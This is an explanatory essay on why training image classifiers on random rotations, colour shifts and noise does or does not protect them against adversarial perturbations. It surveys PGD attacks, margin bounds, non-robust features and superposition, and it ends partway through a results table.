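# Data augmentation, natural-noise robustness and adversarial vulnerability

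## How does an attack on a classifier differ from ordinary noise?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on randomly altered copies of its data, such as photographs rotated by a few degrees, shifted in colour or overlaid with noise. Each copy keeps the label of the original. The technique is standard in image recognition because a model trained on tilted and grainy pictures makes fewer mistakes on them in use. An adversarial example is also an altered input whose correct label has not changed, but someone has chosen the alteration to make the model get it wrong. Researchers disagree about how much training on random alterations protects a model against adversarial ones.

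Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists work published in 2004 on fooling the simple classifiers in spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a series of photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image network, recognised correctly, and made it label them "ostrich" with changes that a person can hardly see.

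They also compared such changes with random noise on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. One of their networks made no errors under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, and misclassified 4.3% of images when the noise was raised to 0.3. Computed changes averaging only 0.065 per pixel made the same network misclassify every image. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left digits that people could barely read, yet a network still classified about half of them correctly. Whether a change fools a network therefore depends mostly on its direction rather than its size.

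### What a classifier computes and where it errs

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier is a function $f$ from that space to a list of labels. A neural network computes a probability for each label and returns the most likely one. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the average of the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label $y$ of an image $x$.

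The error set, $E$, is the set of all inputs that the classifier labels wrongly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use it in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to describe noise and attacks in the same terms. They assume that an altered image keeps the label of the original, which is safe only if the alteration is modest. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly.

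Hence the need for a perturbation family, the set of changes that the attacker is allowed to make. Rotations of up to 30 degrees are one such family. For changes to pixel values the limit is usually a norm, meaning a measure of the size of the change $\delta$:

- the ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$;
- the ℓ2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

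The usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on a digital image's 256-level brightness scale. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by this amount gives a change with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. One can describe a family of changes by the results it allows or by the operations it allows. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) proves that the two descriptions are equivalent, so rotations and pixel changes fit the same definition.

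Choosing a family of perturbations means guessing what an attacker will do, and norms are popular partly because they are easy to compute with. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

### One error set, two measurements

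Ford and colleagues define two quantities. Let $p$ be the distribution of clean images, $q$ the distribution of images after some random damage, and $d(x, E)$ the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of the error set. Then

$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim q}\,[\,x \notin E\,]$$

$$\text{adversarial robustness} = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim p}\,[\,d(x, E) > \epsilon\,]$$

Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly damaged image falls outside the error set $E$, so it depends on how much of the noise lands in $E$. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image has no point of $E$ within distance $\epsilon$, so it depends on how close the nearest error is to the image.

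Suppose noise is drawn uniformly from the perturbations available to an attacker, and let $r(x)$ be the probability that the label of image $x$ survives a random draw. Corruption robustness averages $r(x)$ over images. An attacker needs only one perturbation that changes the label, so, as *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) observes, an image is vulnerable whenever $r(x)$ is below one. An image that fails on half of all draws and an image that fails on one in a billion are equally vulnerable, though random sampling would be very unlikely to reveal the second. Even $r(x) = 1$ would not prove that an image is safe, because isolated errors of zero volume could remain.

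*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) draws the same distinction between average-case and worst-case performance. Its test set, ImageNet-C, provides a concrete $q$ by applying 15 types of damage, including sensor noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five severities each, without reference to the classifier being tested. Read literally, the paper's worst-case formula, $\min_{\delta} \mathbb{P}[f(x+\delta) = y]$, has the attacker choose one $\delta$ for all images. The definition in terms of $d(x, E)$ is stricter because it allows a different $\delta$ for each image. Most experiments also allow this, and report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker applies the worst change found within the family.

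A classifier can be accurate on images with random noise but fail on nearly all of them when an attacker chooses changes within the same size limit. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.38% accuracy on clean images. Its average accuracy was 91.31% under random changes drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, with a hundred samples per image. When an attacker chose changes from the same ball, accuracy fell to 1.25%.

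Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear classifier to explain why an attack can do more damage than random noise of the same size. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. If an attacker moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the contributions add up and the score shifts by $\epsilon m n$. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and with weights of similar magnitude the typical shift is only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the random shift is about 55 times smaller. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way.

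### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard search method. The attacker starts from a random point inside the allowed set around the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. The attacker takes a small step that way, and if the step has left the allowed set, moves back to the nearest point inside it (the projection). For an ℓ∞ limit, Mądry and colleagues use the step

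$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $S$ is the perturbation family, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection, and they repeat it several times. A single step of size $\epsilon$ is the older "fast gradient sign" attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.

PGD searches for the most damaging perturbation but may not find it, so any figure for robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack may lower. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. They did find signs that PGD comes close to the worst case. When they restarted the search 100,000 times for five images from each of two datasets, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. That evidence concerns networks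 that do not obscure their gradients. NIST warns that the field has a history of defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, so it wants tests with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

### Two changes to the training loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over clean examples, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[L(\theta, x, y)]$. Augmentation puts a second average inside the first. If $T$ is a set of transformations, such as rotations, with a probability distribution over them, the objective becomes

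$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(\theta, t(x), y)\big]\Big].$$

In practice, the training program draws a random transformation each time it uses an image, and over many passes these draws approximate the inner average. The distribution of transformations stays the same throughout training, regardless of what the model has learned. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues called this statistically inefficient and proposed generating new training images from the model's current mistakes.

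Adversarial training replaces the inner average with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

At every step, adversarial training runs an attack, usually PGD, against the current model and then updates the parameters on the attacked images. The next attack targets the updated model, so the training images change as the model's weaknesses change. Searching for these images slows training. In *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, one pass over CIFAR-10 took 3 seconds with random noise and 30 with PGD.

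A maximum is never smaller than an average over the same set, so a model with low adversarial loss on a family of perturbations also has low augmentation loss on it, whichever distribution the random perturbations are drawn from. Low augmentation loss does not guarantee low adversarial loss.

### Three meanings of "augmentation improves robustness"

Suppose someone trains a classifier on random rotations of up to 30 degrees and reports that it has become more robust. They could have based that claim on any of three tests.

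| Claim | Test | Quantity that must rise |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | Rotate each test image at random, up to 30 degrees | $\mathbb{P}_{x,t}[\,t(x) \notin E\,]$ |
| Same-family worst case | Let an attacker pick the worst rotation up to 30 degrees for each image | $\mathbb{P}_{x}[\,t(x) \notin E \text{ for all } t \in T\,]$ |
| Other-family worst case | Let an attacker change pixel values by up to 8/255 and leave the orientation alone | $\mathbb{P}_{x}[\,x+\delta \notin E \text{ for all } \delta \in S\,]$ |

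A classifier is at least as accurate on random rotations as it is against the rotating attacker, who picks the worst rotation. Neither accuracy bounds its accuracy against the pixel attacker, who chooses from a different set of changes.

Training on pixel noise can improve a classifier's average-case robustness without protecting it against an attacker who chooses perturbations from the same family. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with uniform random noise. On images it classified correctly when clean, 99.12% of random perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel left its prediction unchanged, compared with 97.64% under ordinary training. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks, was 0.0% with either kind of training.

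Accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of robustness to noise or attacks. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) compared several augmentation methods on CIFAR-10. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, lowered the error on clean images but gave the network the highest error under attack of the methods tested.

### The dispute

On one view, a model learns little from augmentation beyond the cases sampled, and random sampling almost never produces the cases an attacker would choose. Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as "pockets" that random draws around an image rarely hit. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of images changed by the fast gradient sign attack. Networks trained on random noise with the same per-pixel limit misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type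 of noise, and a network trained on the attack itself misclassified 17.9%. The 17.9% figure overstates the benefit of adversarial training, since Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on large one-step attacks had no resistance to the stronger PGD attack. The result for noise is harder to dismiss, because training on noise failed even against the weaker attack.

Ford and colleagues take the opposing view that errors under noise and adversarial examples share a cause, calling them "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". They argue that the error rates of current networks on noisy inputs already imply that there are errors close to the clean inputs, and report that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to attack. Their noise was far larger than the attacks they tested, whereas Goodfellow's stayed within the attacker's limit, so the two results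 conflict less than they seem to. The choice of perturbation also matters, and *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticizes earlier comparisons for looking at only a few specific ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally makes a network resistant to noise as well, but "not vice versa". In their experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD scored 99.63% under random noise, higher than the noise-trained network, and 46.34% under AutoAttack. However, PGD training reduced accuracy on clean images from 94.85% to 83.83%.

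Much of the disagreement is about the shape of the set of misclassified inputs near a typical image. If the boundary of this set is nearly flat, the share of noisy inputs that cross it determines its distance from the image, so training that removes errors under noise must also move the boundary farther away. If the errors lie in thin pockets instead, training can remove nearly all errors under noise without moving the nearest error farther away.

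## Why might random rotations and colour shifts leave a classifier open to attack?

Rotations and colour shifts alter a picture in only a few independent ways. A rotation has one parameter, its angle. Combining rotation, horizontal and vertical translation, zoom, brightness, contrast, saturation and hue gives eight parameters, while an attacker who edits the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image can change 3,072 values. The geometric case against augmentation is that training on random transformations of this kind makes the model insensitive to the few directions in which they move an image, and the attacker can use the rest.

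### Counting the directions

Let $x(\theta)$ be the image $x$ turned by an angle $\theta$. As the angle grows, $x(\theta)$ traces a curve through the 3,072-dimensional space of images. It leaves $x$ in the direction $v = dx/d\theta$, which lists how fast each pixel value changes as the picture begins to turn. Suppose augmentation succeeds completely, so that the classifier's score $f$ stays constant along the curve. The chain rule then gives

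$$\nabla f(x) \cdot v = 0.$$

Training on rotations makes the gradient $\nabla f(x)$, which a pixel attacker follows, perpendicular to $v$, the direction in which a small rotation changes $x$. It places no other condition on the gradient at $x$. A family of transformations with $m$ parameters imposes at most $m$ such conditions, so with eight parameters the gradient can still point anywhere in a space of 3,064 dimensions.

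Brightening an image, for example, adds the same amount to every pixel value, so a model that ignores brightness has a gradient whose entries sum to zero. This condition doesn't prevent an attack that raises half the values and lowers the other half, which keeps the overall brightness about the same.

Eight conditions add very little robustness if the gradient has no special relation to them. The squared length of a random vector spreads evenly over all dimensions, so on average 8/3,072 of it, or 0.26%, lies in the eight augmented directions. Removing that part would make the smallest ℓ2 change that reaches a flat boundary 0.13% longer. But the gradient of a trained model is not random, and a model that relied on colour cast would have much more of its gradient in the colour directions.

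### A linear example

A linear classifier makes the dependence exact. Let its score be the plain sum of 3,072 coordinates, with a positive score meaning class A and a negative score class B. In $n$ of the coordinates, inputs of class A average $+s$ and inputs of class B average $-s$. The others are nuisance coordinates, which average zero in both classes. An average input of class A then scores $ns$. An ℓ∞ attacker who lowers every coordinate by $\epsilon$ takes $3{,}072\,\epsilon$ off the score, so the prediction flips at

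$$\epsilon = \frac{ns}{3{,}072}.$$

Augmentation that redraws the nuisance coordinates at random adds noise to the score unless their weights are zero. This noise raises the training loss, so training pushes those weights towards zero. Suppose they reach zero and the other weights don't change. The average input still scores $ns$, but the attacker can now lower that score by at most $n\epsilon$, so flipping the classification requires $\epsilon = s$.

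| Nuisance coordinates | ℓ∞ change that flips an average input, before | After | Gain in ℓ∞ | Gain in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.967 s | s | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| 1,536 | 0.5 s | s | 100% | 41% |
| 3,000 | 0.023 s | s | 43-fold | 6.5-fold |

The input has 3,072 dimensions in every row, but the benefit of augmentation ranges from negligible to very large, so high dimension alone cannot show that augmentation is useless. The benefit depends on the share $\rho$ of the squared gradient that lies in the nuisance directions. Removing that share multiplies the ℓ2 distance to the boundary by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, however many directions there are. If half of a model's squared gradient lay in eight directions of colour and position, removing it would increase the distance as much as removing the gradient in 1,536 coordinates.

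After augmentation, an attacker who can change only the nuisance coordinates cannot affect the classifier's output in any row of the table. Against a pixel attacker, even doubling the flipping threshold may not show up in a benchmark. For example, if $s$ is 4/255 and half the coordinates are nuisance, augmentation raises the threshold from 2/255 to 4/255, but an attacker with the usual limit of 8/255 still flips the classification of the average input.

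### How many random copies would a guarantee need?

The counting argument does not apply to pixel noise, which has as many parameters as the image has values, so enough noisy copies might protect a classifier in every direction. In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) worked out how many copies would be needed to guarantee this protection. They start with linear classifiers and data that some linear classifier separates perfectly. The margin of a classifier is the ℓ2 distance from its boundary to the nearest original training point, and $\gamma^*$ is the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves. They ask how small the margin could be if all one knows about a classifier is that it labels every original and augmented point correctly.

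In $d$ dimensions, fewer than $d+1$ augmented points cannot guarantee any positive margin. A total of $d+1$ points for the whole data set can guarantee the full margin $\gamma^*$, but placing them correctly requires knowing the best boundary beforehand. In one dimension, for example, placing one point of each label at the best boundary forces every classifier that fits the data to put its boundary there (a point on the boundary counts as correct for either label). Without knowing the best boundary, one can instead surround a training point with copies that share its label. A linear boundary that fits the data cannot pass between these copies, so it has to stay clear of the point. Surrounding a point in $d$ dimensions takes at least $d+1$ copies.

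Random placement costs far more. Let every augmented point be a training point plus noise of fixed length $r$ in a uniformly random direction, and let $|S'|$ be the total number of augmented points. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the guaranteed margin is at most

$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln|S'| + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}.$$

Two hundred passes over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 produce ten million noisy copies. With that many copies, input dimension $d = 3{,}072$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the guarantee cannot exceed 12% of the noise length $r$. Raising this limit to $r$ would take roughly $10^{665}$ copies.

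Longer noise makes the numbers manageable. Suppose each of $M$ training points gets $N$ copies, with $N \ge Cd$ for a universal constant $C$, and the noise length satisfies $r \le \gamma^*\sqrt{d/(\beta \log N)}$ for some $\beta > 1$. Then with probability at least $1 - Me^{-d} - MN^{1-\beta}$ every linear classifier that fits the augmented data has a margin of at least

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/d)}{d}}\;r.$$

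Taking the longest permitted noise and $d^2$ copies per point guarantees a margin of $\gamma^*/(4\sqrt{\beta})$. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image and $\beta = 2$, this means adding noise about ten times as long as $\gamma^*$ to 9.4 million copies of each image to guarantee 18% of the best possible margin. Rajput and colleagues also prove that noise can be too long. For a data set of two points, once one of the points has $16d$ copies, noise longer than about $15\sqrt{d}\,\gamma^*$ almost certainly mixes the classes so that no linear classifier can separate them. The need for long noise may partly explain why training on noise helped Ford and colleagues but not Goodfellow and colleagues.

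The analysis extends to nonlinear classifiers that give a single label to everything between nearby training points of the same class. For these classifiers, some data sets need about $d+1$ augmented copies of every training point to guarantee any margin, where $d$ is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that would be more than 150 million copies in total.

These bounds cover the worst classifier that fits the data, and a training algorithm may find a much better one. For separable data, one can compute the classifier with margin $\gamma^*$ directly, without augmentation. The random-noise theorems also assume spherical noise, and Rajput and colleagues leave rotations, flips and crops as an open problem. Their proof for noise shows that the noisy copies surround each training point, and that argument fails for rotations. Rotating an image hardly changes the Euclidean length of its pixel vector,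 apart from the effects of resampling and lost corners, so the original and its rotated copies all lie close to one sphere. Points on a sphere never surround another point on the same sphere, so rotated copies could not surround the original, however many there were.

### Covering the space around the data

Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class as a smooth surface $\mathcal{M}$ of low dimension $k$ inside the $d$-dimensional input space. The codimension, $d-k$, is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. In this model, a classifier is robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon$ only if it is correct everywhere in a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around $\mathcal{M}$. The tube has all $d$ dimensions, even though the surface has only $k$.

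Suppose training makes the model correct within distance $\epsilon$ of every training point. Let $X$ be the set of training points, $X^\epsilon$ the union of those balls and $\mathcal{M}^\epsilon$ the tube. If $\epsilon$ is small enough that each point of the tube has a single nearest point on the surface, then under the ℓ2 norm

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}\,X^\epsilon}{\mathrm{vol}\,\mathcal{M}^\epsilon} \;\le\; \frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}}\cdot\frac{|X|\,\epsilon^k}{\mathrm{vol}_k\,\mathcal{M}},$$

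where $V_j$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $j$ dimensions. For a two-dimensional surface the ratio $V_d/V_{d-2}$ is $2\pi/d$. For a fixed number of training points the bound goes to zero as the codimension grows. Take a flat square with sides of length 20. A grid of 225 balls of radius 1 covers the square in a space of any dimension. In 3,072 dimensions the same balls fill at most 0.12% of the tube of radius 1, and filling all of it would take at least 195,000.

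A model can be correct throughout the tube even though training samples leave almost all of it unvisited. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. Let $R$ be the distance from the data to the ideal boundary midway between the classes. If every point of the surface has a training point within $2(R-\epsilon)$, the nearest-neighbour classifier is correct in the entire tube, whatever the codimension. A learner that is correct only within radius $R$ of its training points, and arbitrary elsewhere, needs a training point within $R-\epsilon$ of every surface point. On two parallel flat surfaces, this requires at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many samples. Nearest neighbour does better with the same sparse data because it extends its labels straight outwards from the surface.

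Rotated copies of a photograph are still plausible photographs, so they lie along the data surface and make the sample on it denser. Denser samples help nearest neighbour, but whether they help a neural network depends on what the network does off the surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks against PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 1 on two parallel planes, using 450 points whose unit balls covered both. Attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded, and the size needed shrank as the codimension grew. Denser samples of 1,682 and 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but still less robust than nearest neighbour, which was perfect with the original 450. An attack designed for nearest neighbour did fool it on MNIST, a harder test than the planes, although some of the altered digits had begun to look like the wrong class to people too.

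The number of directions an augmentation covers also does not determine how much training on it will change a model, because what the model learns from one image can affect how it treats others. For example, a linear classifier that must give any 32×32 image the same score at every angle needs weights that are constant around each circle about the centre. This leaves about twenty free weights per colour channel instead of 1,024. Rotation has only one parameter, but it removes most of the model's freedom because the same weights serve all images. This invariance does not make the classifier robust, because its gradient still has thousands of non-zero entries that an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit. A deep network is more flexible and can satisfy the rotation condition differently around each image.

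### Features that survive augmentation

If most of a network's sensitivity lay on nuisance features, augmentation should remove most of its vulnerability. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that much of it lies instead on patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature $f$ as any function from inputs to numbers, and write the two classes as $y = \pm 1$. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation remains positive after an attacker has done the worst,

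$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. In the linear example, each signal coordinate has a correlation proportional to $s$, which an attacker can reduce to $s - \epsilon$. If the limit $\epsilon$ exceeds $s$, all the coordinates that remain after augmentation are useful and non-robust.

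To test whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary network to perturb each CIFAR-10 training image slightly towards another class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, such as a picture of a dog labelled "horse". They trained a new network on this data set in the ordinary way and tested it on untouched images with correct labels.

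| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (fewer classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random classes, a little of the accuracy could come from traces of visible features that the perturbations introduced. With a fixed wrong class, where every dog becomes a horse, the visible features point to the wrong answer, so the 43.7% has to come from the perturbations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% with random classes and 33.4% with a fixed wrong class.

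Augmentation does not penalise a model for using fragile features that survive the transformations. A faint texture that predicts "horse" at any angle and under any tint is as useful on rotated and recoloured images as on the originals. Crawford and colleagues trained a network with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour jitter, attacked it with PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, and then applied the same random transformations to the adversarial images. The network still gave the attacker's chosen label 95.1% of the time, although the attack was not designed to withstand the transformations. If anything, augmentation had selected for fragile features that survive rotation and recolouring.

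Crawford and colleagues also built another kind of adversarial example, which they call "adversarial bugs". These fooled the attacked network but not other networks with the same design and a different random start. The training transformations returned 85.7% of them to the correct label, and networks trained on relabelled sets of them scored only 11.3% and 7.8% on real images. Bugs matter mainly for weak attacks. About 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network hardly changed the output of the other networks at a limit of 3/255, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255.

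Researchers still disagree about whether these fragile patterns should be called features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a truly useful feature should also allow a model to learn good general representations from it alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose, which would make them hard to remove without also damaging the robust features. A result on "robustified" data fits this suggestion. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and found that ordinary training on them gave good robust accuracy. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained this way resisted 42.2% of attacks at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it resisted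 only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The network had still learned fragile features from data built to exclude them, which is a bad sign for any defence that changes the data but not the training objective.

### On and off the data surface

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, divide adversarial examples by whether they lie on the surface formed by natural images. An on-surface example is a natural member of its class that the model misclassifies, such as a letter with a slightly different slant. An off-surface example is an image that the data-generating process would never produce. To know the surface exactly, they generated their own images by rendering the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random translation, shear, scale and rotation.

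In one experiment, researchers ran an ordinary pixel attack on an image, then looked for the nearest point on the surface formed by the image's transformed versions. They almost always got back the original image, which means the perturbation had left the surface nearly at a right angle. This is weak evidence for a special off-surface weakness, because random noise would do almost the same. The transformations have six parameters and the images 784 pixels, so a random direction has less than 1% of its squared length along the transformations. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's measurements on data lying on two circles have the same problem in high dimensions. With one dimension perpendicular to the circles, 88% of attacks were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, against 11% for random directions. With 500 such dimensions, the share of attacks was 93%, but nearly every random direction would also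 be that close to perpendicular.

The link with test error is better evidence. Stutz and colleagues varied the size of the training set from 250 to 40,000 images. As test error fell, so did the success of attacks that adjusted only the font images' transformation parameters, which kept the altered images on the surface formed by possible font images. The researchers conclude that on-surface adversarial examples are generalisation errors. The success of ordinary pixel attacks hardly depended on test error, except in networks trained on pixel attacks.

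Rotation and translation move an image along this surface, so augmenting with them should reduce on-surface errors. Choosing the worst transformation at each step reduced test error more than choosing at random. Neither result is a reason to expect augmentation to help much off the surface. However, the networks were small and the images simple, and nobody knows the surface for photographs. Even on small pictures of clothing, Stutz and colleagues' learned approximation produced on-surface examples that were not close enough to real errors, and the relationship was weaker.

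A classifier with a very low error rate can still be vulnerable to attacks that use points on the data surface. In the LessWrong essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack M. Davis describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues with two classes of points on concentric spheres. A network trained on a million points made no errors on 10 million random ones, but its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that cut through the spheres, so it still misclassified some points on them.

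A perturbation can carry real class information and also lead off the data surface if natural images contain the fragile pattern for "horse" only together with the shape of a horse. Adding that pattern to an image of a dog would then produce a combination not found in the data. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) separates on-surface from off-surface directions by how much the data vary along them, so a direction with little variation can be off-surface and still help classification.

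### Too many features for the space

Another explanation is that the weakness comes from how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with $n$ units can hold $n$ features in perpendicular directions. If only a few features are active at a time, it can store many more by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this overlap is at least one cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one.

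Let features $i$ and $j$ have directions $\vec f_i$ and $\vec f_j$. Activating feature $i$ by an amount $a_i$ also makes feature $j$ appear active by $a_i\,\langle \vec f_i, \vec f_j\rangle$. On ordinary inputs these false signals are few and small, and the network learns a threshold that suppresses them. An attacker can make them add up. If fifty features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the target appears active at 0.5, although each feature contributes only 0.01. The false activation passes to the next layer, where the attacker can do the same again.

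Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks packed in more of them, and vulnerability rose with the packing, apart from one dip where features had settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

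The evidence from ResNet18, a real image network, is weaker. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in such a network or measure it directly. As a proxy, Gorton and Lewis used the error of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. They found lower error in the more robust networks. If the error is a good proxy, this supports the claim that robustness affects superposition, but not that superposition affects robustness, which the explanation requires.

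The experiments varied feature rarity and adversarial training, not augmentation, but the mechanism suggests that a random rotation or tint will rarely activate many overlapping features in a combination whose effects add up. Training on such changes would therefore put little pressure on the network to separate those features.

### How much of the space is open in real networks?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how large a region a network assigns to a class. They started from random noise images and adjusted each one until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. They then estimated the number of dimensions the resulting images occupied as $(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2 / \sum_j \lambda_j^2$, where $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the images' principal directions. This is 1 if all the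 variation lies along one direction and 3,072 if it is equal along all of them. The estimate was about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class.

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions that were lower-dimensional and farther from random starting points. Part of this pattern may come from the method. When a network assigns a noise image to a class after a very small adjustment, the collected image is still mostly the original noise, which varies in every direction and so raises the measured dimension. A high dimension and a short distance would then be two signs of the same weakness, rather than one causing the other.

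The networks in between are the most informative about the counting argument. One with 43.21% robust accuracy had class regions of between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions, and even the most robust networks averaged about 250. A network can therefore resist many attacks even when most directions remain open in this sense, provided the attacker has to move far enough along them. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that adversarial examples consistently become easier to construct as the input dimension grows. They leave open whether this is mainly because of how high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data or because of the networks' architecture.

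## Does training on random rotations stop an attacker who can only rotate?

The geometric argument applies only to an attacker who can move an image in directions that training never varied. An attacker who can only rotate and shift the image is the easiest for augmentation to stop, because the attack has three parameters and training on random rotations and shifts samples all of them.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested this case on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their attacker could turn an image by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on the two small data sets and 24 on ImageNet. Black pixels filled the space that opened up at the edges. They compared four ways of choosing the transformation:

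- **Random:** take a single random draw.
- **Worst-of-10:** draw ten at random and keep the one on which the network does worst.
- **Gradient:** run 200 steps of PGD on the angle and the two shifts, instead of on the pixels.
- **Grid:** try every combination of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, 775 in all.

The augmented networks trained on random draws from exactly the range open to the attacker.

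| Data set and training | Unaltered | Random | Worst-of-10 | Gradient | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.0% | 90.9% | 79.9% | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |
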